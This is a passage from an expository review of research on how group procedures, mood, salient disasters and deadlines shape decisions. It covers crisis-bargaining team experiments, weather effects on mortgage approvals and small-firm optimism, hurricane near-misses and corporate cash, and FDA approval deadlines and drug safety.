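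Being in a pair made almost no difference by itself. In the second half of the experiment, members of random pairs were slightly less willing to fight than people on their own, though the evidence was borderline. The reluctance came from those who had spent a long time agreeing on an effort level in earlier rounds. Having to reach agreement may discourage a group from acting, which is a point in favour of time-consuming procedures.

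Members who had kept the same partner chose the contest more often than members of new pairs. Loyalty may explain this, or some pairs may have stayed together because both members enjoyed fighting.

Pairs facing one person were the keenest of all. Many thought they had a better than even chance of winning, although pairs won 50.4 per cent of these contests. Overconfidence explained only part of their enthusiasm. Ke and colleagues speculate that belonging to a group may feel better when the opponent is alone, or that people may have fewer qualms about attacking one person.

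The voting rule cannot explain any of these differences. Each member of a pair chose separately, and a coin flip settled disagreements, so a pair was exactly as likely to fight as its members were on average. Being in a group, especially one larger than the opponent's, changed what individual members wanted.

### One vote is enough to fight

Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, changed the voting rule. Their game models a crisis between two countries. A coin flip makes the first side strong or weak, and only that side learns which. It can concede, for a small loss, or escalate. If it escalates, the second side can concede or fight. A strong first side wins any fight and a weak one loses, so a weak first side that escalates is bluffing.

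The researchers ran 19 sessions with 334 people. Some played alone and others played in teams of five, which voted without discussion. Each session was meant to include ten rounds of each of four games with different payoffs, but a software crash ended one session after two games. Some teams decided by majority, while others fought if even one member voted to fight. This second rule is the reverse of a veto on release, and it resembles a company where any one of five divisions can ship a product on its own.

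The table shows how often the second side fought after an escalation.

| Cost of conceding | Cost of losing a fight | Individuals | Majority teams | Teams where one vote is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 72% | 77% | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 59% | 42% | 92% |
| 3 | 18 | 34% | 19% | 55% |
| 4 | 20 | 39% | 46% | 85% |

Letting one member start a fight made the teams much more aggressive in every game. Members probably tried to compensate by voting more cautiously, but not by enough to offset the rule. In the third game, the teams fought 55 per cent of the time. They would have fought 87 per cent of the time if all five members had voted independently and chosen to fight as often as individuals did. The majority teams fought more often than individuals in two games and less often in the other two. When they moved first with a weak hand, they bluffed less often than individuals in all four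 games.

Kim and colleagues explain the results with a model called team equilibrium. It resembles the committee model of Kerr and colleagues, except that each vote also depends on what the member expects the other side to do. A member votes to fight with probability

v = e^(λF) / (e^(λF) + e^(λC))

where F is the expected payoff from fighting, C is the payoff from conceding, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly votes respond to the difference between them. The voting rule turns these votes into a team decision. In equilibrium, each side's expectations match how the other side actually behaves. With one value of λ for the whole experiment, the model correctly predicted in 21 of 24 cases whether players would fight more or less often than standard game theory says they should.

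Under the model, pressure could change a group's decision without making any member more aggressive. When λ is zero, members ignore the payoffs and vote at random. A team of five then fights 31 times out of 32 if one vote is enough, and once in 32 if everyone has to agree to fight. If exhaustion or fear made votes more random, the voting rule would largely determine the outcome. Kim and colleagues did not test this, since they put nobody under stress.

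Teams responded more to incentives than individuals did. In the regression, a given difference in expected payoff affected teams' decisions about one and a half times as strongly as individuals' decisions, under either rule. Even so, teams' behaviour was no closer overall to the standard prediction than individuals' behaviour was. A group can respond more to incentives than its members do and still have a procedure that pushes it towards a fight.

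### Emotion and time pressure

To test whether groups dampen a hot state, an experimenter needs to compare individuals and groups in both calm and hot states. Comparing them only in the hot state would not be enough, because groups sometimes bid more than individuals even when nobody has tried to excite them.

Researchers have often induced fear, anger and craving in individuals, but they have seldom induced these states in whole groups and compared the groups with individuals on the same decision. The older jury experiments with emotional publicity come fairly close to this design, but their samples were tiny.

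Among the auction experiments, Karmeliuk and Kocher's comes closest to testing whether hot states affect groups as they affect individuals. They filmed participants and used software to read emotions from their faces. Emotions affected bids, and the size of the effect did not differ between individuals and teams. Taken at face value, this means that members' emotions carried over into their team's bids, even though teams reasoned better in some of the auctions.

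This result is not strong evidence. The researchers measured emotions but didn't induce them, so a promising bid may have caused the excitement rather than resulted from it. Because participants within a session kept meeting one another, each auction format had only five independent sets of teams and six of individuals, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Karmeliuk and Kocher also note that their slow auctions, with a known value for each bidder, were not well suited to producing auction fever. *Teams and individuals in standard auction formats*, the later version by Karmeliuk, Kocher and Schmidt, is slightly more cautious in its abstract, saying only that emotions "seem to play a role".

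None of these three studies compared a short deadline with a long one, so they also cannot show how time pressure affects a committee's judgment, such as when the time for discussion shrinks from a week to an afternoon. Sutter and colleagues set no limit on how long bidders could take. Ke and colleagues gave every pair one minute to discuss its effort, with 20 seconds more if the partners disagreed. Karmeliuk and Kocher gave teams a limited time to agree, and a team that failed to do so earned nothing from that auction.

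Laboratory comparisons provide strong evidence about how procedure affects a bias and whether incentives explain a choice, because the experimenter controls both procedure and incentives. They provide little evidence about whether a temporary state changed the decision, whether the people deciding shared that state, or whether their judgment recovered afterwards.

### What groups of strangers leave out

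The auction teams stayed together for an hour or two, and many of the other groups for only a single round or stage, so their members had little reason to fear one another. An employee who contradicts her boss may risk a promotion or her job, as the later case of Nokia's managers illustrates, while a participant who contradicts her teammates risks only a moment's awkwardness. Kertzer and colleagues did include groups with a hierarchy, but a leader appointed for one experimental session has no power over the others' careers. Their finding that hierarchy made no significant difference may not extend to hierarchies in which leaders have that power.

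A reviewer who will take the blame for an accident has a reason to resist a rush that everyone else enjoys, while a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to join it. The auction experiments exclude this conflict by design, since every member of a team received the same payment. That makes the comparison with individuals easier to interpret, but it removes one of the main reasons people in companies disagree.

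Specialist roles are mostly missing too. Everyone on one of Karmeliuk and Kocher's teams knew the same value for the prize, and any member could have done any other's job. In a company, one engineer may be the only person who understands a fault, and the people who decide may hear about it third-hand. Specialists could dampen a hot state if they work away from the excitement and others listen to them, but they could have no effect if the summary that reaches the deciders omits their doubts. Members of an expert group that advised a bidder in the real licence auctions told Sutter and colleagues that company representatives took its proposals into account. A team of three equals around one computer does not reproduce this arrangement of advisers and deciders.

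Kim and colleagues shuffled their teams after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or repay a favour. People who work together for years learn whose warnings to trust, but also which objections are unwelcome. In Wuhan, the established pairs were more combative, which suggests that even a few rounds together may matter, though selection could account for some of the difference.

Money and feedback also differ between these experiments and release committees. Participants in the bargaining game earned about $32 on average, and those in Wuhan about $10. The bargaining teams played up to 40 rounds in about 90 minutes and learned the result of each round immediately, so they had many chances to correct their mistakes. A release committee might meet only a few times a year, and if it rejects a delay, it may never learn whether the delay would have prevented any harm.

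## Loan approvals on sunny days and company cash after hurricanes

Banks would not let researchers frighten their staff for an experiment, so some economists have looked for events that may change people's moods or fears but have no bearing on the decisions they are making. If a company's decisions change when such an event occurs and change back afterwards, a temporary mood or fear has probably affected them despite the company's procedures.

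### Sunshine and mortgages

Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura (2016), in *Clouded Judgment*, studied mortgage applications to 7,748 American lenders between 1998 and 2010. Approving a mortgage is a small release decision, and lenders make tens of thousands of them a day. They compared each day's decisions in a county with the cloud cover there during working hours, measured from 0 (clear) to 8 (overcast). They used sunshine as a stand-in for mood because people in earlier studies had reported better moods on sunny days.

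On average, lenders approved 65 per cent of applications. The approval rate was 0.52 percentage points higher on perfectly clear days than on other days in the same county and month, and 1.13 points lower on fully overcast days. This comparison rules out many other explanations, such as sunny counties being richer or more people buying houses in spring. The effect is small but not trivial. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of cloudiness changed approvals about a ninth as much as the same move in applicants' loan-to-income ratios.

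Cloud cover on a given day does not help predict whether a borrower will repay. Loan officers also typically took four weeks to gather credit and employment records and decide on an application, so the weather on the day of the decision is a poor guide to the applicant's mood when applying. Officers reviewed as many applications on sunny days as on cloudy ones, and the applications looked equally good on paper.

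The effect lasted only for the day. Approvals did not rebound over the next five working days, so some applicants seem to have missed out on loans because of cloudy weather, rather than just waiting longer for a decision.

Loans approved on sunnier days defaulted more often. When cloud cover on the day of approval was one standard deviation (about three points) lower, the share of loans that defaulted within two years was 0.07 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 2.6 per cent. This estimate allows for differences in credit scores, paperwork and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A rough calculation suggests that it is believable. The same change in cloud cover raises the approval rate by about 0.48 points, so fewer than one in a hundred approved loans are extra ones. Those extra loans would have to default about 12 per cent of the time to explain the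 difference, and borrowers who only just qualify might well default that often.

The result for loan size is harder to believe. The average loan, typically 84 per cent of the house's value, was 1.08 percentage points higher on clear days than on overcast ones. The extra approvals make up only about 2 per cent of clear-day loans, so to cause this rise they would need to average roughly 140 per cent of the house's value, and few lenders would write such mortgages. Perhaps officers also turned away safer borrowers in good weather, which a theory about mood doesn't predict, or the loans differed for some other reason. The details of approved loans came from a separate dataset that covers about two thirds of the market and records when each loan was originated, which may not be the day an officer approved it.

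### Where the weather mattered most

If mood affects judgment, it should matter most where loan officers have discretion. Cortés and colleagues found that weather had no effect on approvals for households earning over $100,000, whose applications officers could usually approve without much thought. The effect was largest for households earning between $30,000 and $100,000, and smaller for poorer ones, whom officers were more likely to reject in any weather. This fits the earlier point that pressure distorts close decisions most. The effect also grew during the housing boom of 2002 to 2004, when lenders had plenty of money and supervision was loose. An overcast day lowered the approval rate by 1.92 points in those years and by 0.87 points in the others.

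The researchers could not observe how much each lender had automated its reviews, so they compared small banks with large ones, which typically automate more. A five-point drop in cloud cover raised approvals by 0.80 points at community banks (assets under $2 billion) and by 0.41 points at national banks (assets of at least $80 billion). The researchers found no relation between sunshine and interest rates, which software sets with little input from the loan officer.

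Nobody measured the officers' moods, so sunlight might have affected their decisions in other ways, such as by making them more alert or their colleagues more encouraging. *Weather, Mood, and Professional Work Output*, a conference paper on stock market analysts, reports that unpleasant weather made analysts less active as well as more pessimistic. The loan officers' workload stayed steady, which makes a change in activity a less likely explanation for their decisions but doesn't show that they felt cheerful.

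The average branch had 1.34 loan officers, so one person probably made the decision in most cases. The study therefore shows how an individual's state can affect which loans a company makes, but it provides little evidence about committees.

Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on the same kind of records. Cortés and colleagues cite a study by Duchin, Sosyura and two others in which approvals rose briefly after local sports teams won titles, but they note that the project has been discontinued. *Loan Spreads and Credit Cycles* (Carvalho, Gao and Ma, 2019) offers better support. It examined large corporate loans, which presumably get more scrutiny than mortgages, and found that their interest margins overreacted to recent house-price growth in the areas where the loan officers owned property. However, house prices change slowly and affect an officer's wealth, so the overreaction may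 not reflect a hot state.

### Hurricanes that missed

Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, asked whether a near miss makes companies more cautious. They took 15 hurricanes that struck the US mainland between 1989 and 2008, each causing more than $5 billion of damage, and sorted nearly 12,000 companies by headquarters location. They compared companies in counties near but outside the disaster zone with companies in the rest of the mainland. They treated companies inside the zone separately because those had repairs to pay for and insurance money coming in.

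The outcome was cash as a share of total assets, because companies hold cash partly as a cushion against emergencies. The researchers estimated

effect = change in cash at nearby companies − change in cash at distant companies

so that anything affecting the whole country, such as a recession, would drop out. The table shows the estimates in percentage points of total assets.

| Quarters after the hurricane | Near the disaster zone | Inside the disaster zone |
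|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.68 | −0.31 |
| 2 | +1.16 | −0.34 |
| 4 | +0.59 | −0.40 |
| 6 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| 8 | +0.29 | −0.20 |

At its peak, the increase near the disaster zone was worth about $15 million per company. After two years it was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate was already +0.40 points in the quarter before the hurricane. That could easily be chance, but measured from that level, the peak increase is only about 0.75 points.

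Companies near the disaster zone also became more likely to mention hurricane risk in their regulatory filings. This likelihood peaked at the same time as their cash holdings, though few companies mentioned the risk even then. The increase in cash was nearly as large the second time a hurricane narrowly missed a company, but it disappeared from the third time on.

### Were the managers learning?

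Dessaint and Matray found that a nearby hurricane did not change a county's chance of being hit over the following two years, so the rise and fall in cash did not reflect a change in the actual danger.

Managers might still have learned that hurricanes were more likely than they had thought. Dessaint and Matray worked out what that would look like. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a hurricane at 6 per cent a year, and her uncertainty about that figure has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After a hurricane, she should raise her estimate to about

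6% + (3%)² / 6% = 7.5%.

A year without a hurricane is weak evidence, because most years pass without one. It should lower her estimate by only (3%)², or 0.09 points, to 7.41 per cent. At that pace, half the increase would take more than eight years to disappear, but the companies' cash was back to normal after 21 months.

Nearby companies' sales and investment did not change detectably after the hurricanes, which suggests that they weren't responding to indirect effects such as harm to their customers or demand for rebuilding. Companies that were vulnerable to hurricanes but on average 444 miles from the disaster zone also increased their cash. So did American companies in earthquake-prone places after major earthquakes abroad, even though those earthquakes gave no evidence about the risk at home.

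Together these tests are good evidence that managers reacted to something other than a change in the danger, but weaker evidence of how large their mistake was. A direct hit cost a company about $14 million in market value, and nearby companies faced roughly a 6 per cent chance of one, so the expected loss was about $0.8 million. Dessaint and Matray compare this with the extra $15 million in cash and conclude that managers greatly exaggerated the risk. But a company still owns the cash it holds and gives up only the interest it could have earned. By their figures, that was about $0.4 million a year on an extra $11 million, the average increase over the first year. A calm manager might reasonably pay that to have money available in an emergency.

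It is harder to see why a calm manager would build up the reserve after a hurricane and run it down within two years while the danger stayed the same. Investors also seem to have disapproved, since an extra dollar of cash added 29 cents less to the market value of a company near the hurricane than to that of a distant one.

### Fear, memory or blame

We can't tell from the accounts whether any executive was afraid. Dessaint and Matray explain their results by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. A calm person can make this mistake. The timing also fits fear rather poorly, because the extra cash peaked two or three quarters after the hurricane, around the start of the next hurricane season. Fear would normally have faded by then, although the new season may have made executives anxious again.

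Executives may also have been protecting themselves from blame. Directors who have just seen a hurricane devastate a neighboring county are unlikely to forgive an executive whose company runs out of cash after the next hurricane. An executive could calmly anticipate this and hold more cash until the directors' attention moved elsewhere. The test with foreign earthquakes doesn't rule this out, because directors also see news about those earthquakes.

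Unlike the mortgage study, this one covers companies with boards and several layers of management. Large companies reacted less, which Dessaint and Matray attribute partly to collective decision-making, measured by how often the word "committee" appeared in a company's filings. That measure is crude, and they also found that large companies could borrow more easily and depended less on local markets, which could also explain the weaker reaction. Still, this is some of the only field evidence that committees may dampen a temporary reaction.

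Other studies have found similar reactions among professional investors. In *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that fund managers in a disaster region avoided the stocks of companies there much more than distant managers did. This aversion weakened with time and distance, and better local information did not explain it. In *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, Fich and Xu (2025) examined 357,649 mutual fund votes on environmental proposals. They found that right after a hurricane struck a fund's home area, the fund was more likely to support such proposals at companies the hurricane had not affected. Both studies make it more plausible that disasters sway professionals, though neither repeats the test on company cash.

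### Optimism in small firms

Chhaochharia, Kim and colleagues (2016) used weather to study company plans in *Mood, Firm Behavior, and Aggregate Economic Outcomes*, which appeared in a finance journal in 2019. They used a monthly survey of American small businesses from 1993 to 2012. Member firms of the organization that ran the survey had ten employees on average.

Managers said whether it was a good time to expand and gave their main reason. The researchers scored an answer +1 for a yes because of the economy, −1 for a no because of the economy, and 0 otherwise. They compared these scores with the previous month's cloud cover near the firm, minus the average cloud cover there for the same month in the three preceding years. Subtracting the average isolated unusual weather from the season and the local climate.

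Managers were more optimistic after sunny months. The average score differed by 0.135 between the sunniest and cloudiest tenths of months in each state. Weather from two months earlier had no clear effect. When managers gave their sales prospects as the reason for their answer, the weather made no detectable difference, which suggests that sunshine was not simply bringing in more customers. It also makes sense that mood would affect a vague judgment about the national economy more than one about the manager's own orders.

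The researchers used an instrumental-variable method to test whether this optimism affected hiring and investment plans. They first predicted each manager's optimism from the weather and other factors, then found that the variation due to weather was related to her plans for both hiring and investment. At the state level, sunnier quarters also brought more net job creation and more new businesses.

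The method works only if weather affects the plans through optimism alone, which is a strong assumption for a roofer or a café owner. Optimism caused by the weather appeared to affect hiring plans more than two and a half times as strongly as optimism in general. The weather may also have affected hiring directly, although inaccurate survey answers could produce the same gap.

Again, nobody measured the managers' moods. In a firm of ten people, the manager who answers the survey probably makes the decision herself, so her mood could affect it with little involvement from the rest of the organization.

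The two weather studies also differ on which moods matter more. Overcast days had about twice the effect of clear days on the loan officers, while sunny months had roughly two to five times the effect of cloudy months on the small firms. Each team cites psychological research that predicts its own pattern. Both could be right because the tasks differ, but each result is weaker evidence for a theory that could also explain the opposite result.

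### Cognitive repairs

Some organizations have practices that correct the errors their members tend to make. Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman called these "cognitive repairs" in a 1998 paper of that name. Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair* traces the idea to the puzzle of how people reached the moon despite the many flaws psychologists had found in human reasoning. The three researchers proposed that organizations can make up for some of their members' shortcomings.

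People tend to stop looking once they have found a plausible cause for a problem, so Toyota taught its workers to ask "why?" five times. At Microsoft, software developers dismissed reports that customers could not use certain features, so the company had them watch through a one-way mirror while customers struggled. This made the problem vivid to the developers, but vividness also seems to have misled managers after hurricanes. A vivid example helps people who are ignoring a problem but can mislead people who already give it the right weight.

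Both repairs deal with errors people make when calm. A repair for a hot state has to work when people are least inclined to use it. For example, a team desperate to ship can easily stop at the second "why".

Automated review avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to follow it. The mortgage results give it limited support. Sunshine had no effect on interest rates, which were set by software, but this shows only that taking a decision away from a person removes the effect of her mood. A repair, as Heath and his co-authors use the term, would leave the decision with the person and correct her error.

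The comparison between small and large banks comes closer to testing a fix, since officers at large banks still had some discretion. But large banks differ from small ones in many ways besides automation. At a large bank, someone in another state may have influenced the decision. The researchers would then have measured the weather in the wrong place, and the effect would have looked smaller even if that person was just as susceptible to the weather. In any case, about half the effect remained at the large banks.

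Removing discretion may also have drawbacks. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a study of small-business lending, notes that many lenders still rely on loan officers, particularly for borrowers whose prospects are hard to capture in standard data. The drawbacks may be small for mortgages, because the same study cites evidence that online lenders process applications faster than traditional lenders without taking worse risks. But those lenders can draw on a huge number of past loans, while a company deciding whether to release a new kind of product has few past cases to build a formula from.

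Researchers do not yet know which repairs work best. *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions* reviews experiments on several approaches and finds a lack of studies comparing them. Balarezo, Foss and Nielsen (2024) extend the idea to "organizational repairs", managerial practices that remove obstacles to learning, but their work is theoretical.

A bank could run a better test fairly cheaply by sending a random half of its applications to a second officer and checking whether the weather affected those decisions less than the rest. The second officer's location would matter, because someone in the same office would have the same weather as the first officer.

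## Drug approvals just before a deadline

Unlike weather and hurricanes, many deadlines are set by the organization itself or by a legislature. Because a deadline falls on a known date, researchers can compare decisions made just before it with decisions made at other times. Drug approvals suit this comparison well because regulators record the date of each one, and safety problems they missed often emerge later.

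### How a regulator approves a drug

A company typically tests a new drug in people for five to ten years, and about 90 per cent of the drugs in these trials never reach the market. To seek approval, the company sends the regulator an application of up to 100,000 pages. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives 100 to 150 such applications a year and approves about 60 per cent. Physicians, pharmacologists, statisticians and chemists each review their part of the evidence, and the agency can also consult a committee of outside experts.

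The reviewers decide whether to approve a drug, at what dose, for which patients and with what warnings on its label, the most serious of which is the black-box warning. A team in a hurry can therefore approve a drug it should have rejected, or approve a good drug without a warning it needs.

In the 1950s the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). Reviews grew longer after disasters such as thalidomide, and by the 1970s critics were complaining about the delay. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charges drug companies fees to fund more reviewers. In return, the FDA aims to finish reviewing important new treatments ("priority" drugs) within six months and most others ("standard" drugs) within twelve. Congress later cut the standard deadline to ten months.

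Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* why the FDA takes these deadlines seriously. The agency has to meet them for nine drugs in ten, and it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fails. Once a review is late, it can't count towards the target, so the agency has much less reason to hurry.

### Eleven withdrawals

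The political scientist Daniel Carpenter published the first major study of these deadlines in 2008, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They found that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before a deadline as at other times. Safety problems later led to the withdrawal of 7 of the 97 drugs approved in those two months, compared with 4 of the 216 approved at other times.

They expressed the difference as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of withdrawal in the two groups. The odds are the chance that a drug is withdrawn divided by the chance that it isn't. The raw counts give a ratio of about 4.1. The published figure, presumably after statistical adjustment, was 5.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). For a new black-box warning after approval, the odds ratio was 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5).

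Intervals this wide are compatible with either a slight or an enormous increase in risk. If deadlines made no difference and the 11 withdrawals were scattered at random among the 313 drugs, seven or more would land in the pre-deadline group about one time in 40, so luck is an unlikely but not absurd explanation. A handful of data errors could also decide the result. If just one of the seven drugs had the wrong approval date and really belonged in the other group, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the corrected one about one time in 12, which most researchers would not count as evidence.

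### The second study

Carpenter and three new co-authors returned to the question with more data. They first looked at timing, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell by a factor of nearly twelve by the eighth month. Before 1992, approval in the sixth month had been relatively unlikely.

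Standard drugs provide a clearer test because their deadline changed from twelve months to ten. Approvals clustered in the twelfth month under the old deadline and in the tenth under the new one. The drugs themselves seem unlikely to explain this shift, though the drop in approvals after the tenth month under the new deadline was too small to distinguish from chance.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The FDA and drug companies also issued more safety alerts about these drugs. The researchers then compared pre-deadline drugs with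 similar drugs approved at other times. Some estimates varied with the method, but none showed pre-deadline drugs to be significantly safer.

This confirmation is less independent than it appears, because Carpenter led both studies and most of the 337 drugs must also have been among the original 313. The group approved "at other times" also includes drugs that missed their deadline, some of them presumably because the FDA had asked for more evidence. If those drugs did better later, that would support long reviews, but it wouldn't show that anyone had been careless in the last two months before the deadline.

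Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA writes the label and consults outside committees. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and had to rush the labels. The agency also consulted outside committees less often once it had deadlines. It is unclear whether it consulted them even less for drugs approved just before a deadline, because the difference was significant in only one of the researchers' two models.

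### The FDA's economists disagree

Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA challenged the 2008 study in a letter to the journal that had published it, and Carpenter's reply appeared alongside theirs. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the second study's new dataset contained several clear errors and that its analysis left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After correcting the data and adding more of these variables, they found that the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

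Both sides had something to defend, since the economists worked for the agency under criticism and Carpenter had already published the finding. The economists' objection is believable because the result depends on so few withdrawals. But a dataset this small could easily miss a real doubling of the risk, so their failure to find a significant link doesn't show that deadlines are harmless.

Nobody seems to have overturned the finding that approvals cluster just before deadlines. The dispute is about the safety of the drugs approved then. A recent review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, calls the connection between deadlines and the quality of decisions a "potential link", which seems about right.

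### December, month-ends and Thanksgiving

Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators also rush approvals when no law sets a deadline. They collected 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from the European Union, several of its members, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea.

If approvals were spread evenly, each month would have about 8 per cent of them. December had 15 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month, which had about half as many again as the other ten-day periods. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals in other countries did not. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose in the week before Lunar New Year, while those in the West did not. (Japan is an odd member of that group, since most Japanese people celebrate the new year on 1 January.)

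The formal deadlines don't easily explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and so fall throughout the year, and their length differs between countries. A hidden annual quota doesn't fit the American data either, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers are finishing pending work before a natural break. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), a summary of the research, describes them as preparing for time away from the office.

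Doctors, patients and manufacturers can report suspected side effects to the authorities. Cohen and colleagues counted these reports for each drug and compared drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The percentages below are approximate conversions of their estimates.

| When the regulator approved the drug | Reports in the United States | Reports in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
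| December | 23% more | 18% more |
| Last ten days of any month | 24% more | 8% more |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer |

Three of these six estimates are only borderline significant: the American one for December, and the European ones for month-ends and Thanksgiving. The American differences remained after the researchers allowed for how often doctors prescribed each drug, which matters because popular drugs attract more reports.

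When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10 per cent more reports in the United States, and the European figure was similar. Reviewers might have been hurrying through a larger backlog, or felt pressure because the year's total looked low.

### Were the December drugs different to begin with?

Cohen and colleagues found no sign that regulators leave their hardest cases until the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more likely than others to have an unusual chemical structure or to act on a new biological target, and they had not spent unusually long under review.

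Companies might also time their weakest applications so that decisions are due in December, which would mean submitting standard drugs in February and priority drugs in June. The researchers collected application dates for 1,890 American drugs and found no surge in submissions in those months. Drugs due for a decision in December did not have more reports than others.

That last result rules out one explanation but raises a doubt about the researchers' own. If the FDA tends to approve drugs close to their deadlines, drugs due in December should be approved in December more often than other drugs, so some of the harm from December haste should show up among them. The estimate for these drugs is slightly in the opposite direction, though it is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

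A more serious problem appears in the appendix, which looks separately at reports of deaths and other serious harm in the United States. American drugs approved in December had about 24 per cent more reports of deaths than others. Those approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about 67 per cent more, although American reviewers have no reason to hurry in that week. Since the method shows a large effect where there should be none, it may also overstate the effects for December and Thanksgiving.

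One possible cause is that the analysis counts a drug once for each disease it treats, so a drug with many uses and many reports can enter several times. The margins of error allow for similarities among drugs for the same disease, but apparently not for these repeated entries.

The surge in approvals is much better established than the harm. It appears under several regulators with different rules, and the holiday surges follow each region's own calendar.

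### Lives lost and lives saved

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cost between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure comes from a short calculation. Regulators there approve about 77 drugs each December, a drug approved at another time has about 1,200 reports, and December drugs have 20 per cent more. About 7.6 per cent of American reports involve a death. So

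77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400.

The estimate treats every extra report of a death as a death the drug caused. But a report records only a suspicion, and many of the patients were already seriously ill, while many side effects go unreported. The estimate is best read as an illustration of how much might be at stake.

It also leaves out everyone who benefits from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the haste does more harm than good. If regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review could bring them closer to the right standard, even if it led to more side effects. But a regulator that wanted to be less cautious would have no reason to do so only in December.

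One remedy they suggest is that a regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. That would do little in the United States, where December's share is already just under twice the average for the other months. They also suggest a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a holiday get a final check afterwards. Like the cognitive repairs in the previous section, this leaves the decision with people, but it doesn't rely on people noticing at the time that they are rushing.

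### A hot state or a clear desk?

None of these researchers measured how reviewers felt as a deadline approached, though the reviewers may well have been tired and anxious. The pressure is temporary, since approvals rise before the date and fall after it. When Congress moved the deadline, approvals followed the same pattern around the new date.

Incentives are enough to explain the timing under the formal deadlines. A calm official who could lose part of her budget would also try to finish in the tenth month instead of the eleventh. Carpenter had developed a mathematical model of how agencies learn and respond to deadlines before he studied these drugs, and the Harvard News Office reports that it predicted the pattern he found.

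December is harder to explain this way because reviewers face no formal penalty for leaving a file until January. But many people like to finish things before a holiday. Someone who answers all her emails on the last afternoon before a trip may do it carelessly without feeling any strong emotion. This kind of habit seems a simpler explanation than emotion, though stress may add to its effect in busy years.

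The two kinds of deadline also differ in whom they affect. Each drug has its own legal deadline, so on any given day some reviewers are under pressure and others aren't. The end of the year puts pressure on the reviewer, her supervisor and the colleague who might have objected, all at the same time. The earlier committee examples suggest that procedure protects least in that situation. However, this pressure doesn't come from competitors.

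These studies cannot show whether the FDA's procedures reduce or increase its staff's haste, because they include only the agency's final decisions, not each reviewer's recommendation.

### Why haste might favour approval

Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons why a rushed reviewer might prefer to approve a drug, even though rejecting it would also finish the review. Agencies advertise how many drugs they approve, and journalists compare agencies on that number. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, while the side effects of a bad approval may take years to appear. Nobody can identify the people a rejection saved. And since the FDA approves most applications, approval may have become the default.

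However, Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection before the deadline often just sends the work back to the company, with much less risk to the FDA's reputation. On that view, an anxious agency that is short of time should reject more drugs.

The data cannot show whether reviewers favour approval near a deadline, because both teams studied only approved drugs. Cohen and colleagues could not observe when regulators rejected the others. If rejections also surge in December, reviewers may be finishing more reviews overall without favouring approval. The extra side effects, if they are real, could then come from labels written in a hurry.

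It would be worrying if rushing made drug labels worse. A company with a launch date may likewise spend the final days before it working on the instructions, warnings and limits for a product it has already decided to release.

### When reviewers disagree

The FDA publishes its internal reviews after it approves a drug, so outsiders can check whether drugs that divided its reviewers turned out to be more dangerous than drugs they agreed on.

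For *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues read the files of all 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015 and found a recorded disagreement in 42 of them. In 12 cases, staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug. More often they disagreed about the conditions of approval, such as warnings or further studies, and sometimes about which patients should receive the drug. Nearly nine in ten disagreements were between different specialties or involved the agency's leadership, so specialists in the same field seldom recorded disagreements with one another.

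In *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023) then followed the same 174 drugs. The FDA later took safety action, such as adding a warning, on 38 per cent of the drugs reviewers had disagreed about and 62 per cent of the rest. Of the disputed drugs, 48 per cent had a black-box warning from the start, compared with 31 per cent of the others.

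Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement leads the agency to deal with problems before approval. That fits the idea that hurried reviews leave out label warnings that have to be added later.

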